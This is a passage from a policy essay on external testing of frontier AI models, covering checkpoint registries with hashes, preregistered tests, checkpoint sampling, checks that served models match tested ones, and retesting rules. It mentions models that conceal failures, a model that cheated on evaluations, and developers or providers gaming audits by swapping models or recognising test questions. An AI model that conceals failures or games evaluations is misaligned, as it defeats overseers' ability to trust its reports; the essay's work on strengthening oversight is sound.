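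The register also needs a threshold for which checkpoints to list, because training software constantly saves copies in case a machine crashes. The developer could add an entry for every 2% of a run's planned computation. An auditor can check this easily, but a few hours of honesty training can change a model a lot and would fall below the threshold. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints would too, because it makes a new model with almost no computation. If the threshold were based on ability instead, the developer would have to test a checkpoint to find out whether it has to list it.

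A better rule would require the developer to register a checkpoint before anyone tests it, works with it or sells access to it. A company can't pick the best-scoring candidate without testing the candidates, so this rule covers the versions that matter for selection and leaves out backups saved only in case of a crash. Training software often scores checkpoints automatically, and people will probably argue over whether that counts as a test. Counting it is simplest, because the same software can register the checkpoints.

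Each entry should give the checkpoint's date, its parent checkpoint and the training done since that parent. The list then forms a tree, and a reader can see that Alder's April branch of Tern existed and where it stopped.

The developer also has to keep the model files. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's statement that METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Storage costs little compared with training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so 40 such checkpoints take up 80 terabytes.

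### File a fingerprint of each one

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. Alder can therefore register the hash of its 29 May checkpoint now and show later that it has not altered the file.

The third party could be a government institute, an audit firm or a public log. Anyone can inspect a public log, but competitors would learn when the developer saves checkpoints. A confidential registrar avoids that, though readers have to trust the registrar. In either case, each new entry should include the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can delete or backdate one without breaking all the later ones. The registrar also has to keep its own copy of the latest hash, or the developer could rebuild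 the whole chain undetected.

The hashes take little compute to produce, but readers are likely to infer too much from them. A matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged, not that customers receive it. The developer may also claim to have lost a checkpoint that has become embarrassing. To discourage this, the registrar can request a randomly chosen old checkpoint each month and recompute its hash.

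### Write down the tests and pass marks

Several groups have proposed preregistering AI tests, as researchers do with clinical trials. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends it as the gold standard for designing a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers at minimum to state what results would have changed their conclusion. A report gets full credit only if it also states whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Even the minimum would help, because passing a test means very little if the developer can't name a result that would have counted as a failure.

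The most detailed version is *PREP-Eval*, a six-phase protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. The evaluator sets goals, designs the test and files a plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting any data. At the end, the evaluator files a report that explains every departure from the plan. Filings can be public or go only to a secure third party. For a model still in training, Carro and colleagues suggest naming in advance which tests will track progress and which the evaluator will save for the finished model. This would stop a developer from presenting a progress test as the main result because it went well.

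A dishonest developer could run the test first and file the plan afterwards, which Carro and colleagues call post-registration. They propose letting reviewers demand small changes to the plan, because a finished study can't be changed. That works for expensive studies, but a developer could rerun an automated AI test overnight with the changes included.

Filing the plan before the checkpoint exists is a stronger remedy. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives an example. The researchers first tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026 they filed their protocol and a rule for which future models would count. The rule covered mid-tier conversational models that the same four companies released after the filing and that were available on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. It excluded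 special-purpose variants such as "mini" versions. The researchers then had to use whichever models qualified. Six did, and the main result came from the first, Grok 4.20. Alder could likewise file a plan in May that covers every checkpoint it will list between 1 June and launch.

Someone also has to be able to prove the date of registration. A project on Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects, is building tamper-evident filing for AI evaluations. Its August 2026 update reports early talks with a European auditing foundation about how a third party could verify that the criteria came before the results.

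But a public plan can reveal too much to the developer. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model testing as a game in which a developer trains for whatever it expects the evaluator to measure. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random and keeps the draw secret, the developer does best by improving on everything it thinks might come up.

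Each round of testing reveals some of the tasks, so the advantage fades. Under Truong and colleagues' assumptions, the upper limit on the resulting loss grows in proportion to m/(m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed per round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after five rounds and half after 50. Revealing fewer tasks slows this growth but makes the scores noisier, so they conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task.

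An evaluator can therefore publish the metric, the pass mark and the rule for refusals, and keep the tasks secret. If it files a hash of the task set, it can show later that it didn't swap the tasks after seeing the scores.

Opinions differ on how burdensome preregistration is. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for preregistration across AI research, cites evidence that it can add stress and lengthen projects, though researchers still recommend it on balance. The UK institute uses it to speed up evaluations, according to Carro and colleagues. Both could be right, because the first plan takes time to write but later ones can reuse most of it. Evaluators can't foresee everything when they write a plan. METR, for example, could hardly have guessed how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat. Evaluators therefore need to be free to add unplanned analyses, as long as they label them.

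### Draw the sample

Suppose Alder lists 40 checkpoints of Tern and four of them are bad, meaning that they conceal failures far too often. The evaluator has time to test ten. If it draws them at random, the chance of getting at least one bad checkpoint is

1 − C(N−K, n)/C(N, n)

where N is the number on the list, K the number of bad ones, n the number drawn, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten checkpoints from 40, and about 254 million of them avoid all four bad ones. That is 30%, so the evaluator draws at least one bad checkpoint 70% of the time.

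If Alder chooses the ten checkpoints, it can pick any of those 254 million clean sets. It may do so unintentionally, for instance by fixing the fault and then handing over the ten newest checkpoints.

Five random draws would include a bad checkpoint 43% of the time, and 15 would include one 86% of the time. Getting above 95% takes 21 draws, more than half the list. Even if ten randomly drawn checkpoints are all good, as many as nine of the 40 could be bad, since a random ten would miss all nine about 5% of the time.

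Evaluators can do better if they know something about where the faults are. One bad dataset or faulty grader can spoil several consecutive checkpoints, so bad checkpoints may well come from the same stage of training. Evaluators can therefore use stratified sampling, which draws a set number of checkpoints from each stage. Suppose 20 of Tern's checkpoints come from early reinforcement learning, 12 from safety training and eight from final tuning, and the four bad ones all come from one stage.

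| How the ten are chosen | Bad ones in early training | Bad ones in safety training | Bad ones in final tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Stratified in proportion: 5, 3 and 2 | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Stratified towards the end: 3, 2 and 5 | 51% | 58% | 100% |
| By the developer | Possibly 0% | Possibly 0% | Possibly 0% |

Proportional stratification helps a little when faults cluster and has almost no downside when they don't. With two bad checkpoints in the first stage and one in each of the others, it finds at least one bad checkpoint 69% of the time. Concentrating on late checkpoints makes sense if the evaluator mainly cares about the release, but it gives up much of the protection against faults in versions that only employees used.

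The evaluator could also take the checkpoints that scored worst in the developer's own tests. This is the quickest way to find a fault the developer already knows about, but it doesn't help find faults that the developer's tests can't detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind, which appeared only when staff used a long-running model, after the existing pre-deployment tests had missed them. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

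Combining targeted and random selection is safer. If the evaluator takes the three worst scorers and draws seven at random from the other 37, it has a 59% chance of including a bad checkpoint even if all three of the worst scorers are good. The chance is much higher when the developer's scores correctly identify bad checkpoints. The developer has to file its scores before the draw, because otherwise it could make an innocuous checkpoint look like the worst one.

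The list has to close before the random draw, and the numbers should come from a public source that neither side controls, such as a lottery result. The developer should then hand over the checkpoints within a day or so, which leaves little time for extra training. The hashes would reveal any training that did take place.

Sampling is hardest for capability evaluations because they need helpful-only versions, and Alder won't have one for each of the 40 checkpoints. Building ten would take substantial training time, so an evaluator might ask for helpful-only versions of two or three and use the full sample for propensity tests. Checkpoints from before safety training may refuse so little that they don't need a helpful-only version.

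### Drawing a bad checkpoint and recognising it

The 70% is the chance that a bad checkpoint gets into the sample. The evaluator still has to notice that it is bad.

Suppose the evaluator gives each checkpoint 200 assignments and fails any checkpoint that conceals more than 13 failures. A checkpoint that truly conceals failures in 10% of assignments fails this test about 94% of the time, so the chance of drawing and recognising at least one such checkpoint is 67%. But if the fault appears in only one in 1,000 assignments, 200 assignments have an 18% chance of showing it. The combined chance falls to 17%, and drawing more checkpoints won't raise it by much unless the evaluator also runs far more assignments.

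For cheap automated tests, it may be better to test every checkpoint than to sample. Dividing the same 2,000 assignments evenly would give each of the 40 checkpoints 50. Suppose the good checkpoints conceal failures 3% of the time and the evaluator flags any checkpoint with four or more concealed failures. On average, it will flag three of the four bad checkpoints and about two of the 36 good ones, and it will miss all four bad ones less than 1% of the time. It can then retest each flagged checkpoint on 200 new assignments. Spreading the assignments this way makes almost no difference for the fault that appears once in 1,000 assignments.

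Random draws are most useful where each checkpoint takes days of expert attention, as in red teaming or open-ended investigation.

### Choose dates that don't depend on a launch

Most outside testing happens just before a launch, so a model that never launches may never face it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from the public for more than four months, and argues against such delays unless developers also delay internal use. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates that Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026, so tests tied to launches would have reached the internal models late.

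With fixed calendar dates, the evaluator tests whatever exists on, say, the first Monday of each quarter. METR's four-week window in early 2026 worked roughly like this, and companies could plan around it because they knew the dates. Unannounced dates would prevent that but would disrupt both sides more.

The registry makes the test date less important, provided the developer keeps the files. An evaluator that arrives in July can select a checkpoint from April, even if Alder abandoned that branch in May. The testing schedule then mainly determines how long a fault can go unnoticed. Three months is a long time for a fault to go unnoticed in a model that employees use every day, so the most capable internal model probably needs its own test before broad use.

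None of this replaces a test of the release checkpoint. If Tern launches on 26 June and the quarterly test falls on 6 July, customers will have used it for ten days before any external evaluator tests it.

### Report every result against the list

The final report should state whether each checkpoint in the draw passed, failed, was left unfinished or was withheld, and give the reason for any withholding. A sentence such as "Alder listed 40 checkpoints, we drew ten, eight passed, one failed and one test broke" is more useful to readers than a page about the eight that passed. It also removes most of the doubt about what a missing result means, because readers know that a test took place.

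Developers will object that the number and dates of their checkpoints are trade secrets. The evaluator can publish the totals and give the full list to a government institute. The evaluator can also withhold findings that would help an attacker and report that it has done so.

The likely failure is an incomplete count. An evaluator under time pressure may leave out a broken run without saying so, or a developer may withhold awkward transcripts. Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently cannot confirm that a transcript is complete. If the evaluator runs the tests itself, numbers the transcripts in advance and keeps its own copies, it can at least see when one is missing.

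### Checkpoints left off the list

These probabilities hold only if the list is complete. If Alder leaves off its four bad checkpoints and lists the other 36, the evaluator can test all 36 and find nothing wrong. Hashes don't help, because the developer files no hash for a checkpoint it leaves off.

Archivists have the same problem. APTrust's *4.2.9 Independent mechanism for verifying the integrity of the content* describes an archive that is supposed to hold 20 years of a company's email. Even if every message is genuine and intact, an auditor who finds three days without messages needs records from outside the archive to tell whether the company was closed or somebody withheld the mail.

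For checkpoints, an auditor has to start from those other records and look up each item in the registry. Starting from the registry only confirms the entries that are already there. If the records name 40 checkpoints and the registry lacks four, a random sample of ten will include at least one of the missing checkpoints 70% of the time, by the same formula as before. Software can usually check all 40, in which case the auditor is certain to find all four.

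**Computing logs** show how much work each group of chips did. Suppose Alder has 10,000 chips, or 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Registered training accounts for 15.2 million, customers for 5 million and declared experiments for 0.9 million. The remaining 0.5 million, about 2%, could easily be idle time and crashes. But if the April branch took 30,000 chip-hours, the unexplained time would be enough for 16 more branches of that size. Computing logs can therefore rule out a large hidden run, but not a short branch. Alder also writes most of these logs itself, although a cloud company's bill would be an independent check on the total. Researchers are working on ways to verify what a data centre is computing, but *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the tools aren't ready to deploy.

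**Deployment and testing records** can reveal smaller omissions from the registry. Servers normally record which model answered each prompt from an employee or customer, and every model named there should have a hash in the registry. Testing records are even more useful. A developer that picks the best of several candidates has to test them all, so its test results should include the ones it rejected. To hide them, it would have to delete results that its engineers need or run the tests somewhere the auditor doesn't look.

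**Staff testimony** covers what the machines didn't record. An auditor can ask several engineers separately which branches they abandoned that quarter and why, then compare their answers with the tree. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's, and someone with that access would probably hear about an abandoned branch from colleagues. Testimony is limited, however, because most employees know only their own part of the work and depend on the company for their pay. A named executive should also sign a statement that the list is complete, which gives that person a reason to check with staff first.

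Most missing entries will probably be mistakes, such as a researcher trying something over a weekend and forgetting to file it. If every omission brings a penalty, people will hide the ones they discover. It would be better to accept late entries without penalty, mark them as late and show whether anyone had already tested the checkpoint. A pattern of late entries that all have bad scores would then stand out.

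Today, a developer can bias testing just by withholding information. A determined developer could still get around these measures, but it would need to falsify several sets of records and persuade a number of people to keep quiet.

### A proposal to file hashes before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposes a rule that includes part of this protocol. A company would file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait at least X calendar days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface. The company could keep training the checkpoint during the wait.

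The rule would cover a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A minimum capability threshold would exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, such as a model already causing damage, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with that incident. The body that set the standard would then confirm or revoke the decision.

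annawang leaves open the size of the penalty and the deadline for reviewing an emergency release. It is also undecided whether the wait ends after a fixed time or when the developer meets some condition, and whether it starts with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is "sufficiently similar" to the version the company ends up using. The last option matters a great deal for selection because someone has to judge the similarity, and the o3 results show that two versions from the same line can differ widely.

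The post is mainly about gaining time for safety testing, and its rule doesn't fully guard against selection. In annawang's scenario the developer files a hash and then tests, but the rule restricts only use beyond safety testing. A company could test 20 candidates without filing any, then file the one with the best results and wait ten days. Requiring the hash before the first test would prevent this. The developer would still do the testing, so the evaluator would also need the right to choose models from the list.

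### Delay, security and fewer checkpoints

A registry can avoid most of the delay that is the most obvious objection to it, because it doesn't need waiting periods. Filing a hash can be automatic. Testing a draw takes longer, but some existing testing windows would have room for it. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An evaluator can also test earlier checkpoints during training and leave only the release checkpoint for the end.

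Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to simulate what would happen if companies had to wait before using each new frontier model for AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. Some people also regard the delay as a benefit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants speed limits on AI development written into law, alongside testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

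Security is a harder problem. The hashes are harmless, but the rule on keeping files requires a company to store dozens of models it would otherwise delete. Some of these have dangerous abilities and no safety training, and a thief would need to steal only one. The company can encrypt old checkpoints and keep them offline, and the evaluator can run its tests on the company's machines so that the weights stay there. A time limit on storage, perhaps two years, would also help. Even so, a developer with poor security might reasonably be told to fix that before it starts an archive.

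The last objection is that developers will save fewer checkpoints if each one triggers a test or a waiting period. annawang considered also blocking further training during the wait, but rejected the idea partly for this reason. Any registry creates a weaker form of the same incentive.

The effect of saving fewer checkpoints depends on how many are saved and who chooses when to save them. Suppose a fault is present during one continuous tenth of a training run, and the evaluator can test ten checkpoints. If Alder saves 40 at even intervals, four will have the fault, and a random ten will include at least one of them 70% of the time. If Alder saves only ten at even intervals, one will have the fault, and the evaluator can test them all. With only five, the fault falls between two checkpoints half the time. Saving fewer checkpoints therefore does little harm until the gaps between them are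 longer than the period when the fault is present. Letting Alder decide when to save is worse at any number, because it can skip the weeks when the model behaves oddly. The registry should set a minimum saving frequency before the run starts, in addition to listing every version that anyone tests or uses. Developers already save copies often to protect themselves against crashes, so they would mostly just have to keep them.

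## Check that the tested model is the one in use

In May 2005, a wall containing K15, an insulation board made by Kingspan, passed a large fire test. Kingspan changed the board's chemistry in 2006 and put small holes in its foil facing, but kept using the 2005 result to sell it. It didn't withdraw the test report until October 2020. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated the 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London block of flats, describes the case in *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024).

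Kingspan's technical director hadn't expected the changes to matter much. The old and new foams were chemically similar, and the holes took up less than 0.5% of the surface. But the foil's manufacturer had warned that the holes could let burning gases escape. In December 2007, a wall containing the new board burned so fiercely that the testers stopped early, fearing for the laboratory. Three more walls failed in 2008. Kingspan kept selling the board and, in breach of its contract, didn't tell its certifier about the changes. The inquiry found that Kingspan had acted deliberately.

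The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* says that when Kingspan went back to testing its K15 insulation, it used modified or trial versions instead of the one on sale. For years, customers relied on results for boards they could not buy. Kingspan (2021) told the inquiry that K15 made up only about 5% of the insulation bought for Grenfell Tower, and that new tests supported its earlier claims. The inquiry blamed the spread of the fire mainly on the cladding panels, which another company made.

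OpenAI applied test results from a near-final version of o1 to the released model because the later training was incremental. This was much like the reasoning of Kingspan's director, though OpenAI disclosed what it had done. Both judged that a change wouldn't matter because it was small. There are six ways to check instead, ordered roughly from the weakest, which take the fewest resources, to the strongest, which take the most.

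| Method | What it shows | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Who is responsible if the versions differ | The signer knows the facts and is honest | Almost nothing |
| Hash | Two files are identical | The servers load the file that someone hashed | Almost nothing |
| Repeated tests | The public version behaves similarly on those tests | The developer doesn't treat the tester specially | About the same as the first test |
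| Output comparison | Whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance | The tester has a reliable reference and the same settings | Often under $1 |
| Secure hardware | Which weights and code ran | The chip is sound and its maker is honest | From a few per cent extra to many times the normal cost |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular model produced a particular answer | The proof refers to the tested model | Up to several minutes per answer |

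### Signed statements and hashes

A signed statement that customers get the tested version does not prove which model the developer's servers run, but it makes a named person answerable if it is false. A promise may achieve little when nobody checks it, as Kingspan's contract with its certifier shows. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that only contracts currently deter providers from secretly swapping models.

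Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that developers have a motive to swap versions between testing and release, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the most useful commercially. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about the model. A statement that includes this ID is more useful than one that gives only the name "Tern".

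Comparing the release file's hash with the registered one also catches honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong checkpoint. But someone has to compute the hash from the file the servers load, which an outsider who can only send prompts can't do.

A hash also can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Quantization changes the file's hash, and so do weeks of extra training. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask what changed, though the change may be harmless.

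### Repeat the tests after release

Repeating the tests on the public version directly checks whether the model in use behaves like the one in the report, which is what most readers want to know. This works even if the developer won't reveal anything about its servers. The evaluator should ideally run both versions side by side, so that it doesn't mistake a change in its own tools or scoring for a change in the model. This requires the developer to keep the tested version available. Charnock and colleagues argue for such lasting access, partly because it makes results easier to replicate and cherry-picking harder.

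A provider can defeat a repeated test if it recognises the questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could send known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The evaluator can make this harder by writing new tasks of the same kind and sending them from ordinary accounts.

Similar scores don't prove that two models are the same. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. That difference hardly matters to an evaluator who cares only about general knowledge, but two versions can match on one behaviour and differ widely on another, as o3's checkpoints did. Repeating a test therefore supports only the findings from that test.

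### Compare the outputs

An evaluator can also look for any difference in how two versions write, whether or not it affects safety. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheap way to do this. They send the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service they want to check, and collect several answers from each. They then measure how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test score is

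similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy and one from the service match at only 9. The score is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the score would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is too large to be due to chance, the evaluator calculates the score for many pairs of sets that do come from the same model.

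Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia and ten answers to each. In the median case, the test detected quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) 77.4% of the time. It also detected extra training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on code, which the prompts didn't cover. This is encouraging for comparing checkpoints, since a released version usually differs from the tested one by extra training.

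They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than $1. The test doesn't show why a service differs, but quantization or a badly implemented setting could explain many of the failures. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but he did this work at Stanford and didn't share it with the company before publication.

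A provider that swaps models only occasionally is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) was designed to solve this problem by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusting for shifts that affect all the answers, and counting the remaining outliers. Using 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents, and a few minutes of computing, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms less than 7% of the time for each of 26 honest services.

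But in one of the other settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, and API-TAIL detected it only 7% of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. Two checkpoints from the last weeks before a launch may be even more alike.

These methods mostly need a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, concludes that outsiders can only compare a closed model service's answers with its earlier ones. An evaluator with early access should save a few hundred answers to fixed prompts and compare them with the public version's answers after launch. A difference would justify asking the developer what changed. Finding no difference is weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same kind of test on unofficial services,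 warns that a pass does not certify that a provider is serving the right model.

A government institute or auditor that holds the weights can run a better check by replaying the provider's answers. Tiny variations in the arithmetic can make the same model answer the same prompt differently, even when its settings rule out random choices. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs under these conditions. *DiFR* therefore gives the provider's answer to a trusted copy of the model and checks, token by token, whether the copy would have chosen the same token. For an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match.

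### Secure hardware and cryptographic proof

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't see into or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip measures the software loaded there and signs a record of it, which outsiders can check.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link a test result to a model using a sealed area of a chip. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the evaluator loads its encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material. The chip runs the tests and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the weights, test code and questions. When the developer later serves customers from another sealed area, the software there checks the hash of the weights against that record and stops if they don't match. Each customer can get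 signed evidence that an answer came from the tested model.

The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the sealed area and $0.12 on an AI chip. The model had to be quantized to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the unquantized model. The record proves which model produced the lower score, but someone still has to argue that the score applies to the full model.

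Newer AI chips also have sealed areas. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one, and it lost less than 3% of its speed when serving 64 requests at once, or about 15% with a single request. Slowdowns of that size are a weak reason for developers whose models fit on such hardware not to use it. Customers still have to trust the chip's maker and hope nobody finds a way into the sealed area, as researchers have with earlier designs.

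Cryptographic proofs let testers check which model produced an answer without trusting a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, and attaches to the answer a proof that it came from those weights. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights, but it is slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one such proof for Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards. Its own method takes milliseconds because it reveals and checks only part of the calculation, but that part includes some of the weights, which a developer may not accept.

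Research is moving towards proofs that cover more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove that an answer came from a committed set of weights, hidden prompts, number formats and rules for choosing each token, and to let anyone check the proof on an ordinary computer. Such a proof would connect an answer to most of the configuration. But neither a proof nor a sealed chip shows that the model is safe or that the original test was sound.

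### Matching weights do not mean a matching configuration

Kingspan relied on a test of complete walls, so a pass applied only to the specific combination of board, cladding and fire barriers tested. The cladding in the 2005 test was a cement board that nobody would have used on a real building. Kingspan still told customers that K15 itself had passed and was suitable for tall buildings in general. The result would have been misleading even if the company had never changed the board.

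A model's behavior depends on its configuration as well as its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would pass any check of whether their weights match, but only one of them blocks high-risk hacking requests. Some of the output tests are designed to ignore differences in configuration. *API-TAIL* treats different system prompts and sampling settings as legitimate, because honest companies serve the same weights in different ways. A pass is therefore weak evidence that customers get the tested system prompt.

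The developer should hash the configuration as well. It can put the system prompt, tool list, filter versions, default reasoning effort and sampling settings in one file, and register that file's hash beside that of the weights. If groups of customers have different settings, each group needs its own entry. Secure hardware can attest to this file too, but only if the software in the sealed area loads its settings from the file. A filter that runs on another server would need a separate check.

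### How much change voids a test

Developers update their products too often for external evaluators to repeat every test each time, so evaluators need a way to decide when an old result still applies. One way is to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference between two versions that the evaluator will treat as unimportant. The evaluator has to choose this margin before seeing the results.

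Suppose the released Tern conceals failures in 10% of assignments and Alder updates it in July. The evaluator decides that a rise of less than 3 percentage points would be acceptable. An ordinary statistical test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, so a small, careless test will usually find no significant difference. An equivalence test makes the opposite assumption, that the rate has risen by at least 3 points, and Alder needs enough data to rule that out. (Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.)

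The number of scenarios needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of the two versions and d is the margin. The 1.645 gives a version that is 3 points worse at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives an unchanged version an 80% chance. With both rates at 10% and a margin of 3 points, n is 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0009, or about 1,240.

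If the old version conceals 124 failures in 1,240 scenarios, the new version passes if it conceals no more than 136. If each version were tested on only 200 scenarios, an unchanged version would pass only 26% of the time, so Alder would have a reason to pay for the larger test.

| Largest rise allowed, from 10% | Scenarios per version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,130 |
| 2 points | 2,780 |
| 3 points | 1,240 |
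| 5 points | 450 |

Running the same scenarios on both versions can reduce the number of scenarios needed, because some are hard for both. If the correlation between the two versions' results is 0.5, about 620 scenarios are enough for the 3-point margin.

Equivalence tests are much less practical for rare failures. For example, cover-ups happened once in 100,000 interactions with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Showing that such a rate has not doubled would take about 1.2 million interactions per version, and probably only real use would provide that many.

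Small increases can also add up. If the evaluator compares each update only with the one before, the rate could rise from 10% to 20% over several updates without any of them failing. The evaluator should therefore compare every update with the version that outsiders originally tested.

### Rules for retesting

Some developers' rules for retesting have depended on how much work went into a new version, rather than on how it behaves. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under its framework from the same year, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. These rules are easy to apply, and they make sense for dangerous abilities,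 which tend to grow with training, but they are too coarse to catch changes in a model's tendencies or safeguards. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably have fallen well below either developer's thresholds.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to an equivalence test. It lets a developer treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one, which can exempt the new model from outside evaluation. The developer must have found no materially different risk scenarios and know of no change likely to increase the risk. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must also be no higher than the old one's, within a negligible margin of error. The code doesn't put a number on "negligible". Quick benchmarks also mostly measure ability, so a new model could meet that condition while concealing failures more often than the old one.

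Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lightest level of outside access, with prompts only and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. That is sensible if a test has shown that the update is minor, but a developer's description alone does not show this.

A better rule would depend on what changed. If the hash of the weights changes, the evaluator runs the automated equivalence tests for abilities and tendencies, along with a short safeguard test. If only the filters change, it repeats the safeguard tests. If the developer changes the system prompt or adds a tool, the evaluator runs the tendency tests, and also the ability tests if the change could help the model do more. If the model fails any of these tests, the evaluator does a full retest, including the expert work that can't be automated. For urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, the developer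 should be able to release the change at once and have outsiders test it afterwards.

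## Decide who can enforce the rules

If an evaluator asks Alder for the abandoned April branch of Tern and Alder refuses, the evaluator's options depend on whether its right to test comes from a contract, a position inside the company, or a law. Refusing has few consequences for Alder if nobody else hears of it, so it matters who learns of a refusal as well as who can make one.

| Source of power | Who picks the version | Who can refuse | Who hears of a refusal |
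|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing contract | The developer | Either side | Usually nobody else |
| OpenAI's embedding pilots | The developer picks the models or the training run, and the evaluator works within that choice | The developer | The public in some cases, and sometimes a board committee |
| EU law | The developer for routine tests, the EU's AI Office for its own | The developer, at the risk of a fine | The AI Office |
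| US state laws | The developer | The developer | Usually nobody else |

### What a contract leaves to the developer

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that it intends to release or that are ready for release. It provides helpful-only versions and non-public information when it considers them necessary for the evaluation. An evaluator can argue that it needs more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

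OpenAI has published contract excerpts that make the terms of the agreement confidential, along with anything the evaluator learns about the company during the work. An evaluator that asked for an older checkpoint and didn't get it would therefore probably need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but by then the model may well be obsolete.

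The evaluator can also withdraw, but this is no more visible than the silent exit METR offered companies in its pilot. The developer can invite another evaluator to replace one that leaves and can't get the same model elsewhere.

Contracts also let the developer choose when a review happens. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. A contract can fix this by setting dates or triggers in advance. In principle it can fix most of the other problems too, since the two sides can agree to any lawful term, but it is difficult to get a developer to sign such a contract.

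### The pledges of September 2026

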